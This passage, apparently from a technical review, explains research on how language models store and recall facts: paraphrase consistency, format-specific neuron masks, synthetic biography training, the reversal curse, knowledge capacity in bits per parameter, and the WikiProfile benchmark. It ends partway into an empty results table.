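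Elazar and colleagues calculated consistency for the 31 relations in which each subject has only one right answer. BERT-large was the most consistent model they tested, at 61.1%. It scored 92% on capitals but 44% on ownership. Its answers agreed only 78.7% of the time even when two patterns shared their grammatical structure and word choice and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

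The share of facts that BERT-large seems to know depends heavily on how one counts its answers to different wordings of the same fact. It gave the right answer to LAMA's original sentence for 48.1% of facts, to at least one wording for 65.7%, and to every wording for 29.5%.

High consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. A program that always gives each relation's most common answer is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to make the same predictions for different wordings, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy rose slightly. When they left out BERT's usual fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

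Some of the inconsistency also comes from the test. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found that ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, a games console. They removed such duplicates, which left 21,830 facts in 30 relations. The possible birthplaces still include both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", so a model that gives one and then the other counts as inconsistent even though both can be true. Some patterns also produce bad English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Both remaining problems affected the consistency of every model they tested.

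### Larger and newer models

On this cleaned version, BERT-large scored 60%. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, scored 67% with 7 billion parameters and 71% with 65 billion. Hagström and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size added about one percentage point, and conclude that scale alone will not solve the problem. The largest LLaMA got 75% of facts right with the original sentence, but only 43% right with every wording.

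These are still cloze tasks, which do not suit models like LLaMA especially well. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used open questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini rephrase each question, and discarded versions that changed its meaning or stayed too close to the original wording. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed for 92–98% of them that both versions asked for the same thing. The 13 models generated their answers without random sampling, so chance could not explain a change in a model's answer.

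The table shows some results for SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Each answer counts as right, wrong or declined.

| Model | Right, original wording | Right, average over all wordings | Original verdict differs from the majority | At least two different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
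| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changes with the wording, but its verdict changes at least once for almost 30% of the questions. Accuracy stays stable because the model gains about as many right answers as it loses. This may also be why *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, since those tests compared distributions of performance rather than answers to individual questions.

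The last column overstates how often a model's knowledge seems to depend on the wording, because a model that guesses wrongly in one wording and declines in another also counts as unstable. Qwen3 32B is right so rarely that most of its changes are probably of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B looks very stable, but on a subset of these questions it declined 95% of the time.

Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not retrieve it reliably. To improve retrieval, they asked models to rephrase each question before answering. GPT-3.5 then answered 12.3% of questions correctly, up from 9.2%, but the share it answered wrongly rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%, so the gain may come from more guessing. GPT-4.1 gives slightly better evidence that rephrasing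 helps retrieval, since it gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers, but GPT-4o got worse.

In six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the original verdict matched the majority more often, on average, as models got larger, and more often with thinking than without. The averages include two sets of mathematics problems. Neither size nor thinking eliminated the inconsistency, although the study did not include models newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.

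### Learning a fact in one format before another

A different format changes both the sentence around a fact and what the model has to do with the fact. (A question can also swap the subject and the object, which leads to failures known as the reversal curse.) Elhelo and colleagues asked whether a model that learns a fact in one format can use it in others.

The researchers used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, landmarks' countries, companies' headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested each fact in six formats: sentence completion, fill-in-the-blank, open question, multiple choice, true-or-false, and a negative multiple-choice question with two options, such as "What is NOT the capital city of France?" They averaged the results over ten wordings of each format so that one awkward wording would not skew them.

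They tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, copies of the model saved at different points in training. They counted a fact as *emerged* in a format once the average probability of the right answer's first token, rescaled so that chance is zero, exceeded 0.6. They counted the model as competent in a format once at least 25% of facts had emerged in that format.

If all formats draw on the same store, facts should *co-emerge*. Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" by checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30. It should then be able to answer the multiple-choice question about France by checkpoint 30. In general, let $E(f,t)$ be the checkpoint at which fact $f$ emerges in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the earliest at which it emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the one at which the model becomes competent in $t$. The prediction is

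$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

The 230 facts and six formats give 1,380 pairs. Elhelo and colleagues excluded 174 because the fact emerged in that format first, so there was no earlier format for it to transfer from. They excluded another 175 in which the fact failed to emerge on time, because by then the model had lost either the fact in the other formats or its competence in this one. The prediction failed in 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1, it failed in 50.3%. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference to the smaller model's result, but the larger model's failure rate dropped to 33.5% at 0.8. The stricter threshold also left fewer pairs to test.

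The failures show that learning a fact in one format often doesn't make it immediately usable in another. They are weaker evidence against a shared store, because a store could hold facts with different strengths. If France's capital were stored strongly and Bhutan's weakly, and multiple choice needed less strength than an open question, the model would get Bhutan's capital right in multiple choice first and in open questions later, even if both formats drew on the same weights. The low threshold for competence weakens the evidence further, since a model can pass it with only the easiest quarter of the facts.

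The direction of transfer fits this explanation. Elhelo and colleagues distinguish *generation* formats, in which the model has to produce the answer, from *discrimination* formats, in which it chooses between options or judges a statement. Facts that had emerged in a generation format co-emerged in a second format 40–90% of the time, depending on the pair of formats, compared with 3–42% for facts that had emerged in a discrimination format. Both ranges exclude true-or-false as the second format, because the model became competent in it very late and co-emergence was then high whichever format came first. They suggest that discrimination requires less knowledge of a fact than generation does.

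### Do some facts suit some formats?

A second test allows facts to differ in strength and formats to differ in difficulty. It splits the log-probability of the right answer to each prompt into five parts:

$$\log P = m + F + T + I + e$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $F$ measures how easy the fact is across all formats, $T$ measures how easy the format is across all facts, and $e$ is the remaining variation between wordings. The *interaction* $I$ is the part specific to the combination of fact and format, for instance if a model is unusually good at France's capital in multiple choice but unusually bad at it in open questions. If a store were shared in the way assumed here, the interaction would be zero.

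Elhelo and colleagues rejected that at every checkpoint of the 7B model. The share of variance that each part explains changed a great deal over training:

| | Early in training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 84% | 3% |
| Fact | 3% | 35% |
| Interaction of fact and format | 4% | 23% |
| Wording within a format | 9% | 39% |

In the final model, the interaction between fact and format explains a substantial share of the variation, but the fact itself explains more. Facts that are easy in one format therefore tend to be easy in others, as they would if the formats shared at least part of what they use. Wording explains the largest share, so changing the sentence can matter more than how well the format suits the fact.

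The interaction also depends on the scale, so it does not directly measure separate storage. Suppose that moving to an easier format strengthens two facts by the same amount, raising the probability of a weak one from 0.50 to 0.88 and of a strong one from 0.982 to 0.998. On a log-probability scale, the weak fact gains 0.57 and the strong one only 0.016, because the strong one is already close to the maximum. The analysis would show an interaction even though the two facts differ only in strength. This effect could account for some of the 23%, but the experiment does not show how much.

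### A separate mask for each fact and format

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that each format uses, in four other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They dropped sentence completion and, for three of the five relations, added questions that require two steps. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a *mask*, a list that marks every MLP neuron and attention head as selected or not. Gradient descent adjusted the mask over 2,500 steps to minimise

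$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}.$$

The last term penalises large masks. The other three correspond to properties the researchers wanted the selected parts to have, illustrated here with the open question about France's capital.

*Necessity* means the model can no longer answer when the selected parts are set to zero. The loss lowers the probability of "Paris" to chance, which is zero for an open question and 25% for a multiple-choice question with four options. For the discrimination formats, it also raises the probability of the wrong options, so that the model changes its answer instead of losing the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

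*Sufficiency* means that patching in the selected parts' activations restores the answer when placeholders replace "France". The researchers report the share of the lost accuracy that patching recovers. If accuracy is 95% on the intact question, 5% with placeholders and 77% after patching, the recovery is $(77-5)/(95-5) = 80\%$.

*Specificity* means that neither intervention has much effect on anything else. The model should still answer open questions about other countries' capitals and give France's capital in the other formats.

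The researchers also did not allow the masks for one fact to overlap. They trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others. They held back some of the other facts for the specificity test.

| | OLMo-2-7B, official languages | Gemma-2-27B, capitals and official languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the target pair | 29–89% | 10–93% |
| Largest change on other pairs | 8% | 2% |
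| Accuracy recovered on the target pair | 69–102% | 49–100% |

The results for the other models and relations were similar. Switching off the right neurons and heads can therefore make a model much worse at one fact in one format, while it still answers the same question in other formats and other questions in the same format. The masks also worked on wordings they were not trained on, so they are not just tuned to particular sentences.

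The masks separated some formats more cleanly than others. Elhelo and colleagues measured this with an *entanglement* score from 0 (cleanest) to 1, the average of three numbers: the share of the target's performance that survives, the change in other facts in the same format, and the change in the same fact in other formats. Discrimination formats averaged 0.21 and generation formats 0.11. A high score doesn't necessarily mean damage elsewhere, since a mask that removes 40% of the target's performance and changes nothing else scores $(0.6+0+0)/3 = 0.2$. However, when they trained masks for pairs of formats, the discrimination formats again had higher scores, and ablating them did more damage to the other format.

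### Do separate masks mean separate storage?

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that a model at least partly stores the same fact separately for different formats. If all formats instead shared one store and each had its own circuits for reading from it, damaging the store should affect France in every format, and damaging one format's reading circuits should affect every country in that format. The masks had neither effect, so the parts they selected must depend on both the fact and the format. The researchers think anything that reads out a fact only for France already encodes which fact it is for, so it makes no difference whether it is called storage or reading.

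But a part that responds to France may not contain "Paris". One group of neurons might signal that a multiple-choice question is about France, another might do so for open questions, and both might pass this information to the same store of capitals. Switching off the first group would then affect only multiple-choice questions about France. Pasting its activations into a prompt without a country would restore the answer, because the rest of the network is intact and can supply "Paris". Testing other facts about the same country could help show whether the neurons store the capital or only identify the country, but the specificity tests include such facts only in some control questions in the two-step format.

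The training objective is a second reason for caution, because it penalizes masks for affecting other formats and so steers them away from neurons that several formats need. A shared store could therefore exist without appearing in any mask. When Elhelo and colleagues retrained the masks without the ban on overlap, masks for the same fact still shared few neurons, but the retraining kept the penalty for affecting other formats. Overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both masks divided by the number in either, averaged 0.05, which means that two masks of equal size share about a tenth of their neurons. Random sets from the same layers scored 0.004, so the masks overlap much more than chance would predict, even though the training objective discourages overlap.

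Redundancy could also produce separate masks. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that a network can compute the same answer in several interchangeable ways, so the search may assign a different one to each format. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many sets of neurons can support one fact in one format, and suggest excluding the set already found and searching again. Another useful control would be to split the wordings of a single format into two arbitrary groups and try to train a separate mask for each. If that worked as well, the separation would have little to do with format.

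The mask experiments used only facts that the model already answered well in every format, such as 22 official languages in OLMo-2-7B. That makes the separation more surprising, but it also means the masks don't directly explain the failures of co-emergence, which involved other models and facts that were still missing in some format. The conclusion is also limited because all of the facts were simple triples, mostly well-known ones.

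There is therefore good evidence that models depend on partly different neurons to answer the same question in different formats, but it does not establish that the weights contain a separate copy of the fact for each format.

### The same masks with thinking

If a model can reach a fact in several ways, reasoning before it answers might help by letting it use more than one of them. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by switching off the parts of each model that an existing mask had selected and asking the model to write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before its answer.

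In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts for a landmark's country in one format lowered accuracy in that format by 20–72% without thinking, but by only 12–30% with it. Switching off the parts for a different format instead, choosing for each fact the format that did the most damage, lowered accuracy by at most 8% without thinking and by 11–31% with it. The other models and relations showed a similar pattern. With thinking, the models thus depended less on the parts for the question's own format and more on the parts for other formats.

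The researchers predicted this, and there is a plausible reason for it. A model that reasons about a multiple-choice question may first write "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt", which is closer to completing a sentence than to choosing an option. To write that sentence, it would need the parts of the network that help it produce the country's name. It could then copy the answer from its own text.

The second result is less clear-cut than the first because picking the most damaging mask for each fact exaggerates the typical drop, and long reasoning gives an intervention more chances to cause an error. An average over all the other formats would be a useful comparison. The result also doesn't require separate storage, since thinking could equally reach one shared store by several routes.

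### Evaluations that use one format

An evaluation in one format measures how many facts a model can produce or recognise in that format. A right answer doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact elsewhere. If only one format is practical, a generation format is usually the better choice, because success in it better predicted success in other formats during OLMo's training.

A single wording can still be adequate for comparing models. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original questions was close to the average over all wordings, making it a fair estimate of a model's overall performance. But one wording is much weaker evidence of whether a model knows a particular fact. Testing that requires several wordings and preferably several formats.

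In multiple choice, one right answer in several attempts is almost no evidence that a model knows a fact. A model that guesses at random among four options ten times has a 94% chance of being right at least once. Requiring all ten answers to be right reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a million, but it also fails a model that gets one badly worded question wrong.

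## What do models trained on invented facts show?

When a model trained on web text fails to give a scientist's birthplace, researchers rarely know whether the birthplace appeared in its training text. A right answer is also hard to interpret, because that text may have included the same question with its answer. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a population, writing text about it and training a model on that text. They then know which facts the text contained, how often each appeared and in what wording, so they can rule out missing data as the reason for a wrong answer.

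### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people. A program gave each person a random name and five random attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. The employer's headquarters determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. The program then turned each attribute into a sentence, choosing from about 50 templates. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues with five sentences that call her "she".

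They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters only on the biographies, going through them 540 times. Then they *fine-tuned* it, which means they trained it further on a narrower task. The task was to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the model on the same kinds of questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies. The fine-tuning therefore taught the model how to answer questions without showing it the answers to the test questions.

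With one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed on the test questions after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

Rewriting the biographies solved the problem, with the model and the training settings unchanged:

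| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

### Reciting a biography and failing the question

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the language model's activations at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier was almost always correct before the first attribute appeared, when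 the model had seen little more than the person's name.

The first model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding text, as if it had learned that anyone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works at Meta. That rule predicts the training text perfectly because only one person has that combination of details, but it doesn't apply to a question that gives only the name. In an associative memory, this would mean storing the fact under one key and querying it with another. Birth dates fit this explanation, since they came directly after the name in every biography and the model got 33% of them right in the test, while doing poorly on the other attributes. When wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable clue, so the model learns to use it.

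Fine-tuning could also have damaged what the model had learned. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of additions to them. Accuracy improved only slightly.

A model trained to fill in blanks, as BERT is, had a related problem, doing well on birth dates and subjects of study but badly on most other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it learned to predict hidden words from their neighbours, such as the city "Bellevue" from the state "WA", so training did little to link either word to the person.

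Models can also learn to answer questions about people whose biographies have not been rewritten. When questions about half of the people were mixed into the training text from the start, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. Another experiment added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each with its sentences in random order, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to store attributes under names, and to have done so for everyone. Text about famous people on the web may therefore make facts about obscure people easier to retrieve.

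These models were trained only on biographies. In March 2026, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta had already trained on ordinary text. Their paper, *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, has not been peer reviewed. They invented 10,000 people with one biography each. Training on the biographies first and the questions afterwards gave 35.9% accuracy on new people, while mixing them gave 74.7%. A model from the Pythia family scored 10.5% and 48.9%, respectively.

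Llama could still reproduce at least 97% of the biographical facts after the two-stage training, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Its accuracy on questions fell from 79% for the birth date, the first attribute in each biography, to 16% for the employer, the fifth. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a person's job from the model's activations on a question. The classifier did nearly as well on activations from a single biographical sentence, but much worse on those from a full biography. The long preceding text therefore mattered more than whether the text was a statement or a question, which supports the earlier explanation.

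### The reversal curse

The questions so far give the person and ask for the attribute, which is also the order in the biographies. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested the opposite order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. They then tested the model with prompts it had not seen in training, and the version with 175 billion parameters scored as follows:

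| Order in training | Prompts in the same order | Prompts in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Strict marking partly explains the 50%, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name, but it doesn't explain the zeros. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, and found no significant difference in any of them. With 30 facts per test, they could have missed a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 models the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

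Berglund and colleagues tried to help the models reverse facts by adding other facts that appeared in both orders, but this made no difference. A model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so it has the logical ability but doesn't apply it to facts in its weights. The failure isn't limited to fine-tuning. In controlled experiments with synthetic data, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report in *Physics of Language Models* that accuracy was virtually 0% when models had to find a person from their attributes. Among real celebrities, GPT-4 could name the child of only 33% of the parents it had identified, though Berglund and colleagues could not check which order its training text had used.

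Berglund and colleagues give only a rough explanation of the cause. A training step on the sentence above makes the description more probable after "Daphne Barrington", so it may add the film to the model's representation of her. That step doesn't require the model to predict her name from the film, so its representation of the film need not change.

The two-by-two matrix of capitals shows that the weights may still contain the information. If we multiply the transposed matrix by the vector for Paris, $(0.8, 0.6)$, we get exactly $(1, 0)$, the vector for France. But a transformer never applies its weights in this reverse direction when it answers a question.

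Weights can also store a fact so that it can be recalled in either direction. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) constructed an MLP that returns the missing member of a fact triple when given the other two. It uses separate neurons for each missing member, so it effectively stores each fact three times. Ordinary training does little to encourage this kind of storage if the text presents a fact in only one order.

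If so, changing the training task should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this. It reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained partly to fill in missing stretches of text, against 0% for Llama. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

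### Measuring capacity in bits

Invented facts also make it possible to measure how much a model has stored, because researchers know exactly how much information they put into the text. Choosing one birth city from 200 equally likely ones takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, and choosing a birth date from 67,200 takes about 16. In their paper on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, count the possibilities for a whole person as

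$$S_0 = 2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263.$$

$S_0$ is the product of the numbers of possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Each person therefore has $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits of information besides the name. The city where they work adds no information, because the employer determines it.

To estimate how many of these bits a model has stored, they look only at the tokens that state names and attributes, and ignore the rest of each sentence. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the capacity ratio is

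$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}.$$

There are $N_0 = 160$ million possible names. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how low a probability the model assigns, on average, to the correct names and the correct attributes, respectively, with zero meaning certainty. The amount of attribute knowledge credited to a model ranges from zero bits per person if it has learned only the list of possible attributes ($e^{p_2} = S_0$) to 47.6 bits if it predicts every attribute with certainty ($p_2 = 0$).

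Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million invented people, with each fact appearing 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The shape of the network made little difference, and even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits. With only 100 appearances per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. MLP layers therefore seem to help a model learn facts from fewer appearances.

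At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. Each person takes 47.6 bits plus about 2 for the name, so the model could hold around 40 million people, or about 200 million facts at five per person (birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer). But each person would have to appear 1,000 times in the training text. At an average of 73 tokens per biography, that text would come to about 3 trillion tokens. With 100 appearances each, the model could hold about 20 million people and would need about 150 billion tokens.

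### Two bits or 3.6?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They trained models on uniformly random data instead of sentences about people. Random data has no patterns, so a model can only predict it better than chance by memorising it. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Their study included hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

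Morris and colleagues counted everything a model memorised, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, which most of their models had to predict in wording that kept changing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless treats 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier estimate.

One of their control experiments suggests how much this could matter. When each person had a single, fixed biography, models still stored slightly less than 2 bits of facts per parameter. But the choice of templates and the order of sentences in a fixed biography hold up to 43 more bits, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that models waste capacity memorising sentence structure. If a model memorised all of this as well, its total would be roughly 3.5 bits per parameter, close to the higher figure. This estimate is rough because they did not measure the extra memorisation. It also doesn't explain why models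 trained on varied biographies, which have no fixed structure to memorise, don't use the spare capacity for more facts.

The measured number of bits per parameter also depends on other details of the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and very small transformers, the smallest of which stored about 4,900 bits. It found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with less precision also reduces capacity once the precision is low enough. Allen-Zhu and Li could round trained weights to 8 bits each with almost no loss, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Theory gives the rate at which capacity should grow with the number of weights, but the number of bits per parameter has to be measured in experiments.

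### How facts are learned during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow a model's knowledge through training. Their standard model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters. They generated a new biography each time a person appeared in training, and tested the model on sentence templates not used in that person's training biographies. They calculated in advance the lowest loss a model could reach using only the frequency of each attribute, so any lower loss must come from knowledge about individuals.

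The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned the overall distribution, such as which cities are possible birthplaces. Its loss then stayed on a long plateau at the calculated level. Finally, it began to learn about individual people. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

An experiment with attention showed that the model was still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model from scratch, but replaced its attention shares with those from a reference model at a chosen stage of training. The new model had no plateau when the shares came from after the reference model's plateau. When they came from the first 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with shares from an untrained model, probably because early attention goes to the words that express the attribute rather than to the name. Nichani and colleagues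 had predicted such a stage in their simplified attention model. Until attention links the name to the answer, errors in the answer do little to correct the weights that process the name.

Uneven data shortens the plateau, because the model can develop the right attention from a few people who appear often, but it then learns the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge at the end. Zucchet and colleagues think this partly explains the benefit of celebrities.

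As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, though it was less confident about them than about people who were. When it was fine-tuned on new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented the loss.

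The attention shares hardly changed during this fine-tuning, and a small MLP with no attention showed the same pattern of forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the forgetting to changes in the associations stored in the MLP layers. This resembles the interference in the two-by-two matrix, where adding Madrid made the queries for both France and Italy return the wrong capital. As a result, experiments that add invented facts by fine-tuning may disturb the knowledge already stored in the model.

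### From small models to large ones

The effects of wording and order are the best supported outside small models. The gap between two-stage and mixed training appeared in an ordinary Llama model, and the reversal curse appeared in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But invented biographies are a poor guide to famous facts. Web text states that Paris is the capital of France in many wordings and in both orders, so a model is unlikely to tie the fact to one passage. The experiments with one biography per person are more relevant to people who appear in only one or two documents. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare.

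Capacity is harder to extrapolate. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 500 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li extend it to a model with 7 billion parameters, which would store 14 billion bits. They believe this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together, based on an estimated 20.5 billion words in the two rather than a count of their facts. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024, as cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The estimates don't directly contradict each other because Wikidata is a different collection, but a 7-billion-parameter model that could hold all of Wikipedia might still fall far short of holding Wikidata.

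Real training text also contains much that is not worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li simulated this by mixing useful biographies with seven times as much "junk" text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When each appeared 1,000 times, it stored about three-quarters as much as a model that saw each fact 100 times without junk. Starting each useful text with a special token raised the amount stored at 100 appearances from a twentieth to half of the junk-free amount, presumably because the model learned which text was worth memorising. Web addresses could serve the same purpose in real data.

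Two models of the same size could therefore hold very different numbers of facts, depending on their training text. This matters for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which uses factual capacity to estimate the parameter counts of models whose developers don't publish them. Suppose a test suggests that a model holds 200 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it would have 100 billion parameters, but at 1 bit, the rate for facts that appeared only 100 times in training, it would have 200 billion. Comparing the model with published models of known size would avoid the need to choose a rate, but only if their training text was similar.

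## When a model answers wrongly, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model that recites a biography almost perfectly but fails a question about it has stored information that the question doesn't elicit. Researchers can establish this for invented people because they wrote the training text themselves. Outsiders testing a commercial model such as GPT-5 see only its answers, not its training text or its activations, where some researchers look for unexpressed facts. When the model answers wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, in which case more training text or a larger model might help, or it may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it, in which case a better prompt might be enough.

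In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues proposed a way to use only a model's answers to tell whether a fact is missing or out of reach. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and concluded that the best ones had stored nearly all the facts in the test but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them.

### Two tests for each fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. An automated process built on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, wrote the questions, and used Google Search to discard questions with more than one right answer. Each fact links two entities. The one that comes first in the article is the subject and the other is the object. A *direct* question asks for the object, and a *reverse* question asks for the subject.

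One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Its ten questions are:

| Purpose | Number | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 1 | The start of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name, to complete |
| Encoding | 1 | The same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name |
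| Knowledge | 2 | A direct question in two wordings, asking which bassist formed the band |
| Knowledge | 2 | A reverse question in two wordings, asking which band Paterson formed |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions as multiple choice, with four options each |

The encoding tasks imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. The text before the answer averages 116 words. The second encoding task is for chat models, which are better at answering questions than at continuing an article.

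Each model answers every question eight times, with random sampling, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers. If it marks $c$ answers correct and $i$ incorrect, the grade for question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

The grade excludes answers that are only partly right or don't address the question. The researchers also had GPT-5 grade 4,160 of the answers, and it agreed with the first grader on 98.2% of them.

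A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers test encoding only with the model's thinking turned off, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it hasn't stored. They test knowledge with thinking on and off.

### Five profiles

These tests sort every fact into one of five profiles. The table gives invented scores for five facts, as the number of correct answers out of eight. The remaining answers are all incorrect, so a pass requires at least five correct answers. The first two knowledge scores are for the direct questions, and the last two are for the reverse questions.

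| Fact | Encoding | Knowledge without thinking | Knowledge with thinking | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7 | 8, 8, 6, 5 | 8, 8, 7, 7 | Direct recall |
| B | 3, 7 | 8, 7, 2, 1 | 8, 8, 6, 5 | Recall with thinking |
| C | 8, 8 | 8, 7, 1, 0 | 8, 8, 4, 3 | Recall failure |
| D | 2, 1 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Encoding failure |
| E | 2, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 7, 6, 5, 5 | Inference without encoding |

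The model encodes fact B even though it fails one of the encoding tasks, because passing either is enough. Fact C counts as a recall failure even though the model nearly always answers the direct questions correctly. For fact E, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the encoding tasks may have missed a fact it stores. The researchers left out a sixth combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but doesn't encode it. This occurred for less than 0.5% of facts in every model.

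### Encoded facts that models fail to recall

The results for five of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts, were:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
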